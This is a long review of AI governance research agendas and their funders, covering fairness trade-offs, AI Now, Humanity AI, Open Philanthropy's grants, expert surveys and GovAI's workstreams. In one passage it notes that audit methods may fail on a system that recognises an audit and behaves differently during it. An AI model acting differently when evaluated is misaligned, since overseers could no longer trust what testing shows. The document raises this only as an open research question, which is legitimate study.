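"Bias" was one of the ambiguous words. Statisticians call a sample biased when it doesn't represent the population, but to a lawyer the word often suggests prejudice. A representative set of past hiring decisions is unbiased in the statistical sense, yet a model trained on it can still reproduce the prejudices of the people who made those decisions.

Whittlestone and colleagues found even deeper disagreement about "fairness". They explained that, depending on the theory, the fairest outcome is the one with the greatest total benefit, the most equal one, or the one that is best for the worst-off group. In the following example, with invented numbers, a hospital must choose one of three diagnostic systems for two equal-sized groups of patients.

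| System | Correct diagnoses, group 1 | Correct diagnoses, group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| C | 80% | 68% | 74% |

A hospital that wants the greatest total benefit will choose A. One that insists on equality will choose B, although both groups would do better with C. One that puts the worst-off first will choose C, where the worse-off group does best, at 68%. A law requiring only that the system be "fair" would not settle which to choose. Whittlestone and colleagues thought that analysis could expose such disagreements but often could not resolve them, because a libertarian and a social democrat want different things.

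### A worked tension: accuracy and fair treatment

The roadmap focuses on four conflicts. One is between accurate predictions and fair treatment. In the others, personalised services may weaken solidarity between citizens, using data to improve public services may reduce people's privacy, and convenient automation may erode skills that give people dignity.

Whittlestone and colleagues gave the example of an algorithm that predicts who will reoffend, which a jurisdiction uses to help decide who gets bail or parole. It is highly accurate on average, but among people who don't reoffend, it labels black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that produced it keeps its workings secret, so defendants have little chance of challenging the result.

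The invented figures below show how this can happen even when the algorithm treats the groups equally in other ways.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 600 | 600 |
| Reoffend | 300 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 180 | 120 |
| Labelled high risk but don't reoffend | 60 | 40 |
| High-risk labels that prove correct | 75% | 75% |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 20% | 10% |

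A high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, and the algorithm identifies 60% of the reoffenders in each. But it mislabels 20% of the non-reoffenders in group 1 and only 10% in group 2, because the groups reoffend at different rates. If the jurisdiction labelled fewer people in group 1, the algorithm would miss more of that group's reoffenders, or a label would be more reliable for one group than for the other, or both. Whittlestone and colleagues noted that it is often mathematically impossible to satisfy several plausible definitions of fairness at once.

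They used "true dilemma" for a conflict that no technology can remove, such as the choice between these kinds of fairness. A "dilemma in practice" exists only because of present limits on knowledge, tools or time. The algorithm's complexity may be an example, since researchers were developing ways to make models easier to understand without reducing their accuracy. The jurisdiction could use the algorithm now and accept the drawbacks, or wait and fund research. In a "false dilemma", another option already exists. The company's secrecy could be one, because the jurisdiction might buy from a supplier willing to disclose how its system works.

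Researchers would also have to compare the algorithm with judges, who may be less accurate or more prejudiced. They would need to check the records too, because police record more offences in neighbourhoods they watch more closely.

Whittlestone and colleagues warned against relying on cost-benefit analysis alone in true dilemmas, because it can hide controversial value judgements. They preferred public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens work through a controversy with experts and moderators. One resulting research question is when, if ever, a public body may use an algorithm that is more accurate on average but worse for a particular group.

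### Where the roadmap and AI Now differ

Whittlestone and colleagues wrote for people who plan, fund and carry out research and policy work. They also expected the evidence to help government bodies, legislators and organisations that set standards. They gave the example of a British health department writing guidelines on how explainable a medical algorithm must be. The department would need to know how much accuracy doctors would lose by using a simpler model to read scans, and whether there were other ways to check reliability. Banning every model that nobody can fully explain might prevent some clearly beneficial uses.

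Campolo and colleagues had recommended that health agencies stop using black-box systems. Their position is closer to the roadmap's than it first appears, because AI Now's minimum demand was for public testing and review, and a complicated system for reading scans could pass both. The two differ on who must justify using a system. AI Now would require an agency to open a system to scrutiny before relying on it, while the roadmap favours weighing the costs and benefits of each use.

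In its current strategy, the Ada Lovelace Institute retains the roadmap's interest in clarifying concepts. It also plans to study the redistribution of power, going further than the roadmap, which mostly left radical political change aside.

### Humanity AI

American foundations made a much larger commitment in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reported that ten of them had formed a coalition called Humanity AI and would spend $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network joined again, along with the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla foundations and five others. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five subjects: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Its examples under security are driverless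 cars and automated credit decisions, whereas a researcher at GovAI would associate the word with stolen models and engineered pathogens.

Each foundation makes its own grants towards the $500 million, in one or more of the five subjects, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a smaller pooled fund. On 12 May 2026 the coalition announced the pooled fund's first grants, worth $8 million, and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Together these sums are less than 4% of the pledge, so the pooled fund shows only a little of what the ten foundations are funding.

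Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that ten organisations received $500,000 each. AI Now's grant funds policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. Other recipients include the Partnership on AI, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which connects researchers who work with communities. The remaining $3 million supports AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. In the project's first phase, people will meet in public libraries to discuss how communities can direct the creation and use of AI.

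Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) gives communities more control over the questions. It invites work in which the people most affected by AI are defining the goals and setting the agenda, "not just informing it". Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million, so the $10 million could support anywhere from 10 to about 130 projects. The call covers education, labour and the arts, but not democracy or security. Communities can apply to develop audits or challenge surveillance at work, but the call excludes proposals that are mainly research and don't advance community leadership and action. An institute with good questions but no partners would therefore be ineligible, even though the same coalition had just given AI Now half a million dollars. Applications closed on 21 October 2026 (Humanity AI, 2026).

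AI Now has also moved closer to local campaigns. It launched a report in December 2025 on using policy to stop the expansion of data centres, and its staff testified to committees of both houses of Congress in June 2026. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Is Hiring a Local Policy Researcher/Land Use Expert* (2026) advertised a job that had little to do with the subjects of 2016.

### Should research start from observed harm?

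Studying harms that have already happened has the practical advantage that researchers can check their conclusions. If an algorithm wrongly denies people benefits, they can count the errors, recommend a remedy and count again. But researchers who recommend a policy to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether the policy worked or the danger was small all along.

Affected people may also know about problems that experts haven't thought to ask about. Whittlestone and colleagues gave an example from feminism. As long as people regarded private life as outside politics, phenomena such as sexual harassment had no name, and only those who experienced them could see them. A survey written before the term existed would have missed the problem. This is a strong reason to let workers or benefit claimants help choose the questions, even if the experts are well informed and well meaning.

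Findings about present systems can also remain useful when the technology changes. Campolo and colleagues warned in 2017 that software trained on old internet text might associate "female" with "receptionist", and that employers who used it could reinforce inequality. Today's chatbots are far more capable, but they also learn from text that people wrote, so auditors can still test them for such associations.

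However, this approach can miss a harm that hasn't happened yet, because there is no plaintiff, record of errors or community of victims to consult. That is tolerable for most harms, since society can learn from the first cases, but not if the first case is a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. A funder that supports only questions raised by affected communities will rarely pay for tests of that danger, however carefully it chooses the communities.

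Whittlestone and colleagues pointed out that much of the debate about AI relied on journalists' investigations and hypothetical scenarios, so it might exaggerate some uses and overlook others. They recommended surveying how each sector used AI and forecasting what the technology would be able to do.

These arguments support both kinds of research but don't show how to divide the money between them. The severity of a danger that nobody has observed is not enough to make it important, and funders can't afford to study every frightening scenario. Those who study future catastrophes also need evidence, such as tests of what current models can do. Critics also object to the political influence of funders who put catastrophe first, but that objection concerns who has power over policy and doesn't show that the research questions are bad.

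Whittlestone and colleagues left long-term questions to others, and cited Dafoe's agenda as where researchers were setting priorities for those questions. They thought future work should examine how those priorities related to their own. Without that work, some questions may fall outside both agendas. For example, someone needs to find out when methods that work for auditing a parole algorithm will fail on a system that can recognise an audit and behave differently during it.

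### Questions in common

Audits are the clearest shared interest. One auditor may want to know whether a hiring system rejects qualified women, and another whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. Both need access to the system and protection from a company that would prefer a favourable result.

Both groups also study liability, but the same remedy doesn't always work for the harms they study. A court can order a state to pay benefits that were wrongly withheld because of an algorithm. After a catastrophe, the damage might exceed the responsible company's assets, so the threat of a lawsuit would be a weaker deterrent. Researchers who worry about such cases have more reason to consider compulsory insurance, or rules that apply before a system's release.

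AI Now's work on labour began with employers' power over their current employees, while Dafoe asked how countries could tax AI companies to support workers who had lost their jobs. These subjects overlap when an employer can threaten to replace workers who object to surveillance.

Both groups also worry about concentrated power. In the Ford Foundation's *AI Now Institute*, Sarah Myers West, then the institute's managing director, argued that a few companies' control of data and computing power gives them great economic and political power. Dafoe feared that a ruler with advanced AI could rule without the cooperation of soldiers and the public. But the remedies can conflict. Where a project relies on AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to open-weight and open-source ones, which people can download and run without depending on the company that made them. Dafoe thought that in a close race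 it would arguably be safer for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. Releasing a model's files takes some control away from its developer, but nobody can recall the copies if the model later proves dangerous.

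## What the largest funder wanted to know, 2019 to 2024

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest philanthropic funder of research on catastrophic risks from AI in this period. In December 2020 Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, published an account of what it had funded and what it still didn't know.

He defined AI governance broadly, to include politics as well as laws and institutions, but Open Philanthropy funded only work that might improve the outcome of transformative AI, especially by making a catastrophe less likely. Longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to effects on the far future, motivated this part of its giving, so a grant had to concern events large enough to change the course of civilisation.

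The software did not need to be especially advanced. Muehlhauser gave the example of a few narrow systems that automate key parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and so cause an accidental nuclear war. He hoped this was very unlikely, and said it might not be typical of the risks Open Philanthropy would work on, since donations might do little to prevent it.

Researchers did not have to share Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding their work. Muehlhauser thought few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI, and he found this understandable because the issues were speculative and beyond most organisations' planning horizons. He expected much of the funded work to deal with more immediate problems. An analyst of the semiconductor trade could therefore receive a grant without having any view on transformative AI, and readers might not be able to tell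 from the analyst's work why Open Philanthropy had funded it.

### Goals that might do harm

A funder that wants a good outcome decades away has to fund work toward nearer aims, such as a new law or a change in company practice. Muehlhauser called these "intermediate goals" and said it was hard to know which would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might raise economic growth and so make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe.

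He called this problem "sign uncertainty", because the effect of reaching the goal could be positive or negative. Muehlhauser showed in a footnote what it does to the value of a grant. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that a second grant has the same chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

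0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The second grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but it is only half as cost-effective, and Open Philanthropy might reject it for that reason. If harm were as likely as benefit, the expected value would be zero, however cheap the grant.

The same arithmetic explains why a funder in this position would pay for research before much advocacy. A study that reliably identified the harmful cases in advance would let the funder avoid them and restore the second grant's expected benefit to 40 units. No real study is that reliable, and the probabilities are guesses. But Muehlhauser said he encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some other areas, such as funding engineers to do technical safety work.

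Open Philanthropy concentrated on four kinds of work:

- Research on how AI may develop, which capabilities could matter most, and which intermediate goals would help. Grants to GovAI were the example.
- Research and advocacy for the few goals it already favoured, such as better methods for gaining strong evidence that an advanced system is safe.
- Field-building, including scholarships and career advice.
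- Training and advice for governments and companies, for example through the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran seminars on AI for congressional staff.

Muehlhauser admitted that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals it supported, because its expectations were still changing. An applicant in 2020 could learn what kinds of work it paid for, but not which policies it wanted.

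### The grants up to 2020

The post lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Seventeen date from 2020. Because many recipients also did other work, Muehlhauser estimated what share of each grant supported governance work, and put it above 90% for 22 grants. He described the estimates as guesses that played no official part in budgeting.

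Of those 22 grants, 12 went to organisations concerned mainly with security or foreign policy, including four to the Center for a New American Security and three to the Wilson Center. Others funded Dafoe's research and AI Impacts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which later helped AI Now run its workshop on lawsuits against government algorithms, received a grant in 2016. The funder's interests therefore overlapped slightly with those of researchers on present harms, but it focused mostly on policy in Washington.

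According to Muehlhauser, spending varied greatly from year to year, depending on staff time and which opportunities came up. A count of grants also doesn't show their size, and one grant on the list was far larger than the funder's usual ones.

### A new think tank for national security

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant that February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. It created the largest American centre on AI and policy, according to the university's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

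Open Philanthropy expected that if AI continued to progress quickly, people would increasingly demand that governments act, and the details of what governments did could matter a great deal. Those details were hard to foresee in 2019, so Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued for building a source of good advice in advance. Rather than commission a study of which policy was best, the funder chose the advisers and left most of the questions to them.

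Open Philanthropy agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that national security officials concentrated too much on staying ahead in technology. In his report *Technology Roulette*, Danzig had argued that technological superiority is not the same as security, because having the best technology does not prevent accidents or dangers that arise only when many systems interact, such as an arms race or a first strike by a country that fears losing its weapons. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report, so it was not a wholly independent source.

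The choice of people was central to the grant. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence community's research agency, and the funder thought he combined government experience with unusual attention to the risks of new technology. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. The centre planned to assess technology in countries of interest to American policymakers, write reports and briefings with practical options, and train people for policy jobs.

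Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant includes several reservations, even though CSET staff reviewed it before publication. Open Philanthropy thought it might be too early to give useful advice, because people did not understand the risks of advanced AI well. It would also have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Another worry was that regulating AI could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might hasten regulation simply by drawing attention to the subject. This is another example of sign uncertainty, but Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway because it trusted CSET to communicate carefully.

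In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended two further grants to CSET, both for general support: $8 million in January and $38.92 million over three years in August. These brought its total for the centre to about $102 million in less than three years. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* describes a narrower grant that the foundation made in November 2019, of $2 million over two years for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity. The programme was to begin with four areas: an introduction to the subject, AI in attacks, AI in defence, and the risk of accidents in cyber operations. Hewlett's description reads much more like a research agenda than Open Philanthropy's, though the grant was less than a twentieth the size of the founding gift.

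### "Very little consensus"

Muehlhauser wrote more frankly about the field's difficulties when his readers already knew effective altruism. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021) gave his own opinions and cautioned that Open Philanthropy might not share them. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had struggled since about 2015 to find enough grants that promised a high return.

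He blamed three bottlenecks. First, few people were sympathetic to longtermism, perhaps a few thousand by his estimate, and far fewer of them had the skills for AI governance. Most of the grantmaking therefore supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. Second, the funder mostly didn't know which goals these people should pursue, which it needed to know to use them well. Third, research could help identify those goals, but it was difficult to turn the problem into projects that someone without a longtermist outlook could carry out.

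Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. He reported that they had "very little consensus" about which goals would do more good than harm. They also disagreed about whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, less likely, and about how such a catastrophe would most probably happen. He thought they might even agree less than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more veterans and so more opinions.

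This is well-informed testimony, but others cannot check it, since the conversations were private and Muehlhauser chose whom to talk to. He also said that Open Philanthropy could spend large sums on a goal without expert consensus if its own staff were confident enough. In this case, though, he thought the experts disagreed because the questions were hard.

Muehlhauser's advice followed from the disagreement. If nobody knows which policy to promote, a young researcher who spends five years promoting one may waste that time or do damage. Skills, experience and a reputation for good work remain useful whichever policy turns out to be right, so he suggested that people build these up and prepare for an "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last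 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions to fall to officials in the United States, China and a few other places, to leading technology companies, and perhaps to a few semiconductor makers.

Muehlhauser was more discouraging about research on strategy. Several people had attempted it, including him, and he wasn't sure the field had much more clarity as a result. He recommended that most people study many relevant topics, talk to veterans, and work in a government or a leading AI company before trying it. Alternatively, they could answer a narrow question chosen by someone with that experience, even if they didn't know why it mattered. The second route is quicker, but it gives a few insiders considerable control over what newcomers study.

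One objection to waiting is that people who spend a decade becoming credible may find that others have already made the decisions, and may have absorbed the assumptions of the institutions they joined. Muehlhauser acknowledged in a footnote that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time. He called his advice tentative and hoped that some readers would do something quite different.

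In April 2023, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) proposed, among other things, security and safety-testing requirements for advanced models, mandatory reporting of AI incidents, clearer liability for developers, and ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly. Muehlhauser still thought that the United States generally regulated too much, but he made an exception for a technology that half of its experts thought had a reasonable chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Four years earlier, Open Philanthropy had worried that CSET might bring about regulation too soon. The ideas were again Muehlhauser's own opinions, so applicants could not treat them as the funder's policy.

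### A survey for a funder

Muehlhauser's two posts led Open Philanthropy to commission a survey to find out more systematically what experienced people thought. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research to inform funders and other organisations, carried it out. In October and November 2022, its researchers sent the survey to 229 people they had reason to believe were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied.

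The main question in Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* listed 53 possible intermediate goals and asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each. An intermediate goal had to be more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. The researchers gave comparable goals from global health and development, such as creating better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents could also suggest other goals.

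The survey also asked respondents for their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. Someone whose plan relies on a treaty between the United States and China will probably rate the goals differently from someone who relies on one careful company staying ahead. Respondents also estimated the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

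Asking about funding suited a funder, because people can call a goal good without considering whether it deserves money. Rethink Priorities named funders first among the intended readers, followed by policymakers, staff at AI companies, researchers and field-builders. It hoped the results would widen the range of options people considered and help them decide how much to focus on each.

The public announcement gives the number of people asked, the response rate and the questions, but none of the ratings. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), who use these names online, published it on 17 March and put the summary of results in an online folder. Readers had to request access, and the researchers expected them to follow the information-sharing policy in the folder.

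One reader asked why the summary wasn't simply in the post. In July 2023 MichaelA replied that the reasons were in the report, that every request for access had been successful, generally within 24 hours, and that anyone with the link could now open the folder. Access was widened partly because of a new view of the risks and benefits, and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual users. The sharing policy still applied. In March 2026 the page on Rethink Priorities' own website still had instructions to request access.

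### What readers can check

An interested reader could get the findings within a day, but these conditions made them harder to discuss in public, though not for the funder that commissioned the survey. Someone who reads that "experts favour" a certain goal can't check the claim against a published table, and a critic who has seen the ratings must consult the policy before quoting them.

The results also depend on who was asked and who replied. The researchers asked 229 people they considered knowledgeable, and 122 did not reply. If, hypothetically, 64 of the 107 respondents (60%) favoured funding a goal, support among all 229 could range from 28%, if no non-respondents favoured it, to 81%, if they all did. The true figure would probably be well inside that range, but readers would need to know how respondents differed from non-respondents to estimate it. Some respondents may also have worked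 on the goals they rated, which would give them both relevant knowledge and a reason to favour funding those goals.

Events soon made the survey less useful. In a comment on the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, one of its authors regretted that it predated ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, and the political openings that followed. The author warned of "odd omissions" but recommended the report as an overview for people who already knew the basics, and said that two training programmes had put it on their reading lists. The survey could therefore influence what newcomers thought was worth doing, even though its results were hard to cite.

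GovAI published a survey of its own in full at about the same time. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), by GovAI researchers and colleagues, reports how far experts agreed with 50 statements about what companies should do when trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 experts approached, 51 responded. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed, according to GovAI's *New Survey*. The most popular practices included assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit it. The statement that companies should avoid sudden jumps in capabilities met the most disagreement, at 16.2%.

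These results are compatible with Muehlhauser's report of very little consensus. Two people can agree that a company should test its models and still disagree about whether AI progress should slow down. The experts could also easily approve of all 50 practices because they didn't have to divide a budget among them. Their high agreement therefore gives little help to a funder with limited money that needs to know which practice to support first.

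Rethink Priorities published another project that spring only in shortened form, *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023). Guest released a summary and a condensed version of about 5,000 words but withheld the full text, explaining that a few lines of thinking seemed sensitive and that the full version was less polished. Readers could ask for it and say why they wanted it, but might not get it.

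Even so, readers can check some of the reasoning. To estimate how long it would take to negotiate a treaty on training AI models, Guest averaged the time that five kinds of past agreement had taken:

| Kind of agreement | Weight | Mean years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the USSR or Russia | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
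| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, as Guest reported. Guest then lowered the estimate to about four years, assuming that frightened governments would negotiate faster. The table originally gave the longest negotiating time for each kind of agreement instead of the mean, which Guest later corrected. Readers could have found the error by recalculating the average from the table, but they can't check a calculation that appears only in a restricted version.

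More than one institute restricted the circulation of its work. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discusses an earlier survey of people working in AI safety and governance, by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett. Only a summary of the survey was public at the time. Respondents' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. Caution can be justified, because respondents may speak more freely in private and a detailed account of a danger could help someone cause it. Guest put the number of people working on longtermist AI governance at about 100, fewer than had answered the Rethink Priorities survey. But in a field that small, insiders can learn about unpublished work from one another, while a civil servant or an academic elsewhere may not know it exists.

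### Two maps of the field

Two public attempts to organise the research helped outsiders more. In November 2023 the Institute for Law & AI published a literature review by Matthijs Maas that sorts existing work into problems, options and proposals. In 2024 Nathan Barnard and Erin Robertson posted a list of research agendas and unanswered questions on a forum for effective altruists.

Maas included any work that helped to answer part of the question of how to govern advanced AI, even if its author had no interest in extreme risks or was writing about a different technology. The part of *Advanced AI Governance* on problems separates facts about the technology, about who will build and use it, and about when governments can intervene effectively. The part on options covers who could act, what powers they have, and how others might influence them. A researcher who wants to propose licences for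 AI developers can use this structure to identify the assumptions behind the proposal, such as how many developers there will be and whether a regulator could find them all.

Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, were more selective. They chose ten topics, and for most of them explained why further work might reduce risk, mentioned earlier research and suggested the questions that seemed most important to Barnard. They told readers at the start that neither of them had ever held a job in AI governance research or implementation. Barnard had been an independent researcher for less than a year. They also admitted to knowing little about events in the European Union.

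| Subject | *Advanced AI Governance* | Barnard and Robertson |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Lists work on who controls chips and how the cost of training models is changing | Ask what happens if chips stop being the main limit on AI progress |
| Forecasts | Sorts methods, from philosophical arguments to trends in computing power | Prefer data or established economic theory |
| Company practice | Includes safety practices at AI companies among possible policies | Ask whether ethics boards have ever prevented harm |
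| International agreements | Collects proposals for new treaties and institutions | Ask how well past treaties worked |
| Misuse | Includes AI-assisted bioweapons among the routes to catastrophe | Doubt that it deserves much attention from people worried about extinction |

The two documents largely agree on which subjects belong to the field, but Barnard and Robertson often drew on other people's lists, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Maas's review cites a warning, made about AI forecasts, that when many people quietly rely on the opinions of a few, they can seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

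The disagreements are more informative. Barnard expected national security agencies to deal effectively with AI-assisted biological attacks and cyberattacks, and doubted that such attacks could cause human extinction. Barnard and Robertson asked why terrorists rarely seem to use cyberattacks, and whether any terrorist group has really wanted to kill everyone. They argued that the risk from misuse is much lower if none has. Maas recorded both the scenarios in which misuse leads to catastrophe and criticism of the case for extreme risk, without saying which was right. Including both sides makes a review a better guide to the literature, but a funder can't tell from it whether to pay for work on bioweapons.

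Barnard also doubted that international agreements on AI would matter much. Guest was more hopeful and gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously if officials and the public in both countries became highly concerned and longtermists pushed hard for an agreement. Answers to Barnard and Robertson's questions could help settle this disagreement. They asked what made the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so effective, and whether the nuclear non-proliferation treaty achieved much beyond what American and Soviet promises of protection had already achieved.

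The authors' inexperience is a reason to check their judgements about what is neglected, since they may not have known of unpublished work. It matters less for the questions, many of which any competent social scientist could assess. Barnard and Robertson were aware of their limits. They saw some merit in the view that junior researchers should avoid strategy and forecasting, where it is easy to be vague, and urged those who tried anyway to find a solid method.

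Their most distinctive request was for statistical studies. Researchers had written many case studies of regulation in other industries, but Barnard knew of no attempt to estimate how much a new American regulator reduces accidents on average. The authors had also found no good evidence on whether changes in liability law make rare, large accidents less frequent in industries such as oil. They recognised that such studies were missing because good data are scarce and governments seldom introduce rules in a way that leaves a comparable group without them. An estimate would still help a funder with Muehlhauser's problem, because it would be evidence of whether regulation has usually made other dangerous technologies safer.

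## From lists of questions to yearly work programmes, 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT brought AI into everyday politics, governments soon needed advice by particular dates. They held their first major meeting on the most capable models at Bletchley, England, in 2023. Around the Seoul summit of 2024, frontier AI companies committed to publishing safety frameworks, written policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. The European Union's AI Act came into force that August. Each of these events raised questions that needed quick answers, such as what a good safety framework contains.

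GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that governments and companies were making increasingly important decisions about AI without enough staff or expertise. GovAI's stated mission was to help institutions make better decisions. Dafoe's 2018 agenda had offered a new field a long list of questions, whereas GovAI now had to decide each year what its own employees would work on.

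### GovAI's growth

In 2024, GovAI replaced its Policy Team with "workstreams", continuing programmes of research that each cover one subject. It also became fully independent that year. It had left Oxford in 2021, but the charity Effective Ventures had remained its fiscal sponsor, giving it a legal home and handling its administration.

GovAI reports that its spending rose from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025. The research team grew from 11 to 17 people, and the whole organisation from around 30 full-time staff to 40. Staff costs were about 60% of spending in both years, but the share for premises and equipment doubled to about 20%, partly because GovAI moved from Oxford to London and fitted out a new office. It also ran a much larger fellowship programme. Its capacity for research therefore grew less than its spending did.

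For 2025, GovAI named three institutional funders: Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also thanked many donors who gave through two online platforms. For 2024, it named Open Philanthropy (as Coefficient Giving was then called), Longview, the Waking Up Foundation and Frank Batten IV, along with several anonymous donors. GovAI had planned to hire a fundraiser in 2025 to reduce its reliance on a relatively small number of donors. Neither annual report gives the size of each gift, so the reports don't show whether that reliance fell.

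### The plan for 2025 and the work that followed

In 2024 GovAI's three core subjects were companies' risk management, the regulation of frontier AI, and compute governance, which means using control over advanced chips and data centres to govern AI. For 2025 it prioritised the first two and added threat assessment as a third priority, to check claims about AI's dangers against evidence.

By the end of the year GovAI had six main workstreams:

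- **Risk management.** Researchers studied how outsiders could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They also examined policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model.
- **Threat modelling.** This team estimates how much AI adds to the danger of particular kinds of attack. It also worked on a forecasting study of biological risk, which found that language models had already passed thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.
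- **US policy.** Subjects included how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs, and where companies should build data centres.
- **Economics of AI.** One study estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of the tasks at American companies, or 47% if the companies partly integrated the models into their software. In a randomised trial of legal work, AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks tested.
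- **Regulatory design.** Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so researchers forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by 2028. Others asked how to regulate companies that modify somebody else's model.
- **Agent governance.** AI agents can carry out tasks such as making phone calls and buying goods. GovAI researchers and colleagues proposed shared technical systems that would, for example, link an agent to a person who is accountable for what it does.

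GovAI followed most of the plan. It set up teams for risk management and threat modelling, and it published work on companies that modify other developers' models. It had also planned to study whether strict rules would drive developers to other countries, but none of the 28 publications it listed for 2025 has that subject in its title. Agents and economics, which the plan had placed among "other areas", became main workstreams. Compute governance no longer had its own heading, though researchers still used computing power in their forecasts.

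GovAI had warned that it often changes its plans in response to new developments and opportunities. This flexibility helps when a government suddenly needs advice. But a donor who gives general support because of a published plan may end up funding other work.

GovAI repeated the warning when it set out its aims for 2026. It hoped to enlarge the research team by 25% to 50%, to between 21 and 26 people. The risk management team expected to help companies comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the European Union, including by studying how to audit them. The threat modelling team planned to publish its methods, along with models of attacks on the electrical grid and of AI-assisted cybercrime. Work on US policy would follow the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the economists would study what makes some workers more resilient than others when AI disrupts their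 jobs.

### What remained of the 2018 clusters

Dafoe had divided the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. The table compares some questions from those clusters with GovAI's main work in 2025.

| Subject in 2018 | Cluster | GovAI's work in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast AI will progress | Technical landscape | Forecasts of how many models will exceed legal thresholds | Persisted, with a closer link to regulation |
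| Whether outsiders can tell if a system is safe | Technical landscape | Reviews of safety frameworks and a standard for reporting biological and chemical tests | Persisted and grew |
| Displaced workers and inequality | AI politics | Measurements of the tasks and companies that AI could affect | Persisted, with more data and less about global taxation |
| Rivalry and agreements between states | AI politics | A report on sharing AI's benefits internationally, but no separate workstream | Receded |
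| Lasting authoritarian rule | AI politics | No workstream | Receded |
| Which values and institutions an ideal system would have | Ideal governance | No workstream | Receded |
| No separate cluster | – | Agents that act for their users | New |
| No separate cluster | – | How to apply particular laws and company policies | New |

The surviving questions have become narrower. In 2018 a researcher might have asked how quickly AI would improve with more computing power, and in 2025 how many models a rule would cover at a given threshold of computing power. The second question is easier to answer and more useful to an official drafting the rule, but the answer may not matter for long if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

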